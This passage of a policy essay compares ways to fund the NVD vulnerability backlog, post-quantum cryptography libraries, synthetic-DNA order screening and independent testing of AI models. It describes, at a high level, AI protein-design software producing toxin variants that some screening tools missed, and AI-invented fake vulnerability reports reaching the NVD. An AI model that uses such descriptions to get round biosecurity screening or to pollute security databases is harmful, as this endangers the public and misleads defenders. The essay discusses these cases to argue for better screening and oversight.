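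A budget line is also easier to remove than a law. A proposed amendment would write CISA's role in the cyber vulnerability programme into the 2027 defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program*). Officials warned in August that rigid rules could stop the programme adapting (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). A short law that guaranteed the funding and required CISA to publish the budget would avoid most of that problem, but it wouldn't keep experienced staff. In October, Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped to oversee CISA's tracking of software flaws, was reported to be leaving after nearly six years (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*).

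### The backlog at the National Vulnerability Database

A CVE record may include little about how dangerous a flaw is or which versions of a product have it. NIST, the US standards agency, runs the separate National Vulnerability Database (NVD), whose analysts add these details in a form that security software can read. They call this enrichment.

Enrichment of records in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) almost stopped in February 2024. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) finds two causes. The first was a contracting delay. A larger company had bought NIST's contractor, making it ineligible for the next contract, which was reserved for small businesses. NIST had known this since July 2022 but didn't have a new contract until May 2024 or a fully trained team until that November.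 The second was a loss of funding. CISA did not renew its support, which had been nearly $3.8 million in the 2023 financial year, about half of the NVD's funding. The official in charge of the database was unwilling to ask for more money, and NIST's leaders transferred some only after enrichment had been at a near-standstill for more than a month.

NIST then promised to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. That required processing about 6,200 flaws a month, but NIST has never processed more than 5,000. The backlog grew from about 13,000 at the start of June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025.

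Over those 19 months, the backlog grew by an average of about 740 flaws a month, a gap small enough that better management could have closed much of it. The Office of Inspector General found that NIST had no strategic plan for the database and gave analysts other tasks while the backlog grew. From May 2024 CISA ran its own enrichment programme with the same contractor, and the two agencies duplicated at least 21,000 pieces of work. NIST also kept calculating severity scores for flaws that others had already scored. When three of the inspector general's specialists scored a sample, with two assessing each flaw, they agreed only 12% of the time.

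Better management would not have replaced CISA's money, however. The Office of Inspector General estimates that NIST could redirect $800,000 over two years by cutting back on severity scores, and that duplication had wasted another $200,000 since May 2024. Together, these amounts come to roughly half a million dollars a year, about a seventh of what CISA stopped paying. CSO Online's *US government report slams NIST for NVD backlog* (2026) reports that NIST's defenders blame budget cuts, and this gap partly supports their argument.

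VulnCheck counted 100,222 new CVEs in 2026 by 13 November, against 48,150 in all of 2025 (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). A forecast quoted in *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) had put the full-year total at 96,000. New CVEs were arriving at about 9,600 a month, nearly twice the most that NIST has ever processed, so better management could no longer close the gap.

VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the rise in CVEs to people searching for flaws with AI. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds other causes, such as organisations clearing old backlogs and researchers examining software that nobody had looked at closely before. Some entries describe flaws that don't exist. The software company JFrog found that AI had invented 54 of 55 vulnerabilities from one GitHub repository, and that these still reached the NVD (Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding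 the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*). A funder paying per enriched record would have paid for those too.

On 15 April, NIST stopped trying to enrich every published flaw. It now prioritizes those that could do the most widespread damage, and has moved most of the older backlog into "Not Scheduled" (NIST, 2026). Moving the backlog makes it look smaller without processing any of it, but prioritizing is sensible because attackers exploit only about 1.4% of published flaws, a share that VulnCheck says has stayed steady. At that rate, attackers would exploit about 1,400 of the first 100,000 flaws published in 2026, less than a third of what NIST can process in its best month.

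Identifying those 1,400 flaws early is the hard part. Even when CISA had confirmed that attackers were using a flaw, NIST took more than one weekday to enrich it in 34% of the cases the Office of Inspector General tested.

The company that makes the software is usually the best source of the missing details, because it knows which versions it shipped. Working out the affected versions takes NIST's analysts more time than anything else they do, and CISA stopped doing it in December 2024, partly for that reason. NIST is building a tool that will let suppliers submit entries in the right format, but CISA's plan for a "Quality Era", published in September 2026, may not put enough pressure on suppliers to do so. In *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026), Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on software identifiers, says nothing in the plan would fix the growing share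 of CVE records that have no machine-readable identifier. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that NIST was still asking the public in August how to modernise the database.

Two-year grants suit neither catalogue, because the work never ends. Several governments should instead share the permanent cost of the identifiers, as the Institute for Security and Technology proposes. Companies could help pay for the enrichment, an idea borrowed here from the proposal to charge for access to package registries. If 500 firms that build products on the NVD each paid $15,000 a year for guaranteed access and technical support, they would contribute $7.5 million a year, about what the whole database cost in 2023. Everyone else could still get the same data for free, as soon as the paying firms do.

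### Post-quantum cryptography

A large enough quantum computer could break the public-key cryptography that protects most internet traffic. In August 2024 NIST published standards for replacements, including ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. The security of both depends on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Programmers then had to add these methods to libraries such as OpenSSL, and somebody had to check their work.

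A sound design doesn't guarantee safe code. Some early versions of Kyber, the design that became ML-KEM, divided a secret number using an operation that took slightly longer for some values than others. In *KyberSlash*, Daniel Bernstein and colleagues showed that an attacker could recover a key by measuring those differences. The flaw was only in the code, so further study of the underlying mathematics would not have found it.

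Large companies pay for much of the work of implementing post-quantum cryptography. AWS, Cisco, Google, IBM and Nvidia helped found the Linux Foundation's Post-Quantum Cryptography Alliance in February 2024. Open Quantum Safe, a set of libraries that began at the University of Waterloo, has received money from AWS and the Canadian government's cybersecurity centre. The US government estimated in 2024 that moving its civilian systems to post-quantum cryptography would cost about $7.1 billion by 2035, but that estimate is for replacing old systems, and little of the money may reach the people who write the free libraries.

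Here, Mancur Olson's large user does pay for the public good. An internet company that handles a large share of the world's traffic gains enough from a fast, safe ML-KEM to build it without waiting for others. OpenSSL added the new standards in April 2025, and by that October more than half of the human web traffic reaching Cloudflare used post-quantum key agreement. A public grant to OpenSSL for the same work would probably pay mostly for things that would have been done anyway. The gaps are in work those companies don't need, such as libraries for small devices, old protocols and backup methods.

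AI has made the backups more important. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results found by an internal Claude model. Three support the security of some lattice systems, but the main result is a quantum attack on certain lattice problems with extra structure. The ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards both use structured lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group found that the attack doesn't break either standard. It expects the attack to improve, but still advises everyone to continue moving to post-quantum methods. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

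The most common precaution, used by many browsers, is to combine ML-KEM with an older elliptic-curve method so that an attacker has to break both. This protects well against a flaw that an ordinary computer could exploit. It would not help much if the quantum attack on lattices improved, because a quantum computer powerful enough to run that attack could probably break the elliptic curve too. Protecting against it requires different mathematics. For key agreement, NIST chose a backup called HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes, in March 2025 and planned to finish the standard in 2027.

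No company gains much by refining a method it hopes never to use, so this work suits public funding. It also suits a contract like the German ones, although that comparison is an inference, because the results can be checked. The standard defines the correct answers, a test can compare them with the program's, and a reviewer can check that running time doesn't depend on the secret. Some of the checking is automatic, as with the machine-checked proofs for parts of the alliance's mlkem-native library. A funder should pay for repairs along with the review, and settle beforehand who decides if the experts disagree, as PHP's experience suggests.

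Contracts don't cover responding to a newly announced attack, but retainers can. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography in the Go language's standard library, set up a company, Geomys, whose clients pay retainers to professional maintainers. A public funder could pay similar retainers for less popular libraries, but few programmers can write cryptographic code safely, and higher pay may only draw them away from other libraries. Some of the money should therefore go towards training newcomers, as at PHP.

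The details of a new attack sometimes have to stay private even when the code is public. A maintainer can fix an ordinary flaw within weeks, but replacing a cryptographic method everywhere takes years, and an attacker can record traffic today to decrypt later. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that they had restricted access to their recent cryptographic findings. Such restrictions leave very few people able to check whether a result is right or how serious a threat it poses. AI developers should pay for that review, for the same reason they should pay for the triage their models create, but an independent body should choose the reviewers.

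### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A laboratory can send a gene sequence to a company and receive the DNA by post. Nearly all orders are harmless, but a few could help somebody make a toxin or rebuild a dangerous virus. Screening means comparing each order with known hazards and checking who placed it. Everyone is safer when a company stops a dangerous order, but that company pays for the screening and may lose customers to a rival that doesn't screen.

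Two non-profits offer free tools. SecureDNA, a Swiss foundation, keeps the order secret from the servers that process it and the list of hazards secret from the DNA company. The company's computer cuts an order into overlapping pieces as short as 30 letters and disguises each one mathematically. Several servers, each holding only part of the secret key, finish the disguise, and the system looks for matches in the list of hazards, which has been disguised the same way.

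The Common Mechanism, from the Geneva-based organisation IBBIS, is open-source software that companies run on their own computers. It looks for patterns typical of dangerous genes and for the organism that an order most resembles. It then tries to clear any match that a harmless gene would explain.

Philanthropists have paid for most of this. The American non-profit NTI developed the Common Mechanism, which IBBIS took over in 2024. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, had already supported NTI's biosecurity work for years. Such donors can act before a law exists, but a DNA company might hesitate to rely on a service that could shut down when a grant ends.

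A free tool also removes only part of the cost. Suppose a company receives 10,000 orders a month, the software flags 1% of them, and an expert who costs $100 an hour needs an hour to investigate each flagged order. The company still spends $120,000 a year on investigations, which a rival can avoid by not using the tool.

Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt tested companies' screening by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, with the FBI's knowledge. Of 38 suppliers, 36 sent the DNA. The result is alarming, but the buyer was a real organisation and the fragments were not a whole virus, so it doesn't show that 36 companies would have supplied a terrorist. Funders could use regular test orders to measure screening, since companies have little reason to publish their failures. These orders would reveal far more than a count of the companies that have installed a tool.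 They would also help funders judge additionality, because a company that replaces a good commercial tool with a free one adds to that count without making anyone safer.

AI makes hazards harder to recognise. Protein-design software can change much of a toxin's sequence while trying to preserve its function, so the altered version no longer resembles the one on the screening list. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues generated more than 70,000 such variants on a computer and ran them through several screening tools. They reported in *Science* in October 2025 that some tools had missed many of the variants. After the developers updated their software, the tools still missed about 3% of the variants most likely to work as toxins, although nobody had made the proteins to test whether they did.

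A screening tool therefore needs regular updates, much as a software library does. However, whoever updates it can't publish everything, because a list of variants that slip past the tools would show an attacker what to order. Wittmann and colleagues gave their sensitive data to IBBIS, which releases it only to researchers who pass a review, and Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run this system. An endowment suits a small, permanent job like this. But restricting the data means fewer outsiders can check it, so IBBIS should also pay a few independent scientists to try to defeat the tools.

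Donors should keep paying for shared tools and their updates, and governments should require companies to screen. The case for donor funding is an inference from open source, where one team can maintain something that thousands of firms use. The legal requirement is necessary because funding can't remove the advantage a company gains by not screening. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in its Biotech Act in December 2025. In the United States, a May 2025 executive order gave officials 90 days to revise the country's screening framework, and they missed the deadline. Free tools would make such laws easier to pass and to obey, since a small company couldn't argue that it can't afford to comply.

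### Independent tests of AI models

Governments and the public benefit from knowing whether a new AI model could help someone attack a power grid or make a weapon. The developer knows the model best, but it has a product to sell. Independent testing has an additional problem that curl never had, because the developer being tested is often the one most willing to pay for the work.

Some of the tools are open-source software, and the funding methods in the previous sections apply to them directly. In May 2024, Britain's AI Security Institute released Inspect, a framework for writing and running tests. Anybody can use it, including the developers. The British government put £100 million into the institute's predecessor in 2023. The institute's American counterpart, CAISI, is part of NIST, which also runs the NVD. METR, an American non-profit that tests what AI agents can do, relies mainly on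 donations. It has not taken payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to their models.

The tests quickly become too easy to be useful. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched its reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup. A test that costs $1 million to build works out to $200,000 a year if it stays useful for five years, but $1.5 million a year if it lasts eight months. A funder that takes six months to approve a grant may well pay for a test that is too easy by the time it is ready.

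Publishing a test's questions makes the test become less useful sooner, because developers may train on them, even by accident. If the test measures whether a model can help make a weapon, publishing adds a further risk, because a good answer is itself dangerous. The software that runs the tests can be open while the questions stay private, as long as someone other than the developer can inspect the questions.

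FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, shows why. OpenAI commissioned most of its problems and had access to many of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote them didn't know about OpenAI's role until it became public in December 2024. Epoch later said it should have been more open, and it withheld some problems from OpenAI. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the rest, but the secrecy damaged confidence in a benchmark that may have been sound.

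The best evidence about examiners who depend on the people they examine comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. In an experiment with 473 factories, published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors at random to some of the factories, paid these auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The factories also cut their pollution.

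The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of the funding source. Pollution is also much easier to measure than the danger from an AI model, and two honest testers might reach different results on the same model. Even so, the design would transfer well to AI. Developers would pay a compulsory fee into a common fund, an independent body would assign the tester, and another team would repeat some of the work. This is an inference, since Duflo and colleagues studied factories.

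Current policy is closer to the old system in Gujarat. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. An Illinois law will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Both kinds of audit could reveal problems that would otherwise stay private. But an auditor whom the developer can replace the next year has a reason to be lenient, and the public can't judge how lenient from the fee alone.

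Besides money, a tester needs early access to the model and enough time to study it, which now mostly depend on the developer's goodwill. It is hard to write a contract for finding dangers that nobody has thought of, so some of the fund should pay for open-ended work by people who don't have to produce a score. As with PHP's audit, someone also has to decide what happens after a tester finds a serious problem.

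### The four cases compared

Where a cell in the table names a source, the judgement comes from that source. The other answers are inferences.

| Question | Vulnerability catalogues | Post-quantum software | DNA screening | AI testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a funder observe the need? | Partly. Counts are public, but APNIC lists reasons for growth other than worse software | Partly. Outsiders can measure adoption more easily than quality | Only with test orders | Partly. Models still inside a company are hard to see |
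| Is there a trusted recipient? | Disputed. CISA wants to keep the CVE programme, while the Institute for Security and Technology wants a shared international body | Yes, for the main libraries | Yes, though both main non-profits rely on donors | A few public institutes and non-profits |
| Can somebody specify the work? | Yes, for each record | Yes for code, no for responding to new attacks | Mostly | Only for known dangers |
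| Can openness cause harm? | Rarely, once a fix exists | Yes, if it reveals a new attack | Yes. Wittmann and colleagues restricted their data | Yes, if it reveals the questions |
| Is money the main shortage? | Not at first. The Office of Inspector General also blames poor planning at the NVD | No, specialists are scarcer | No, companies lack a reason to screen | No, testers also need access and independence |
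| Which method fits best? | Permanent funding from several governments, as the Institute for Security and Technology proposes for identifiers, with details from suppliers | Contracts for backups and neglected libraries, plus retainers | Donor-funded tools, a small endowment and compulsory screening | A compulsory fee, with an independent body choosing the tester |
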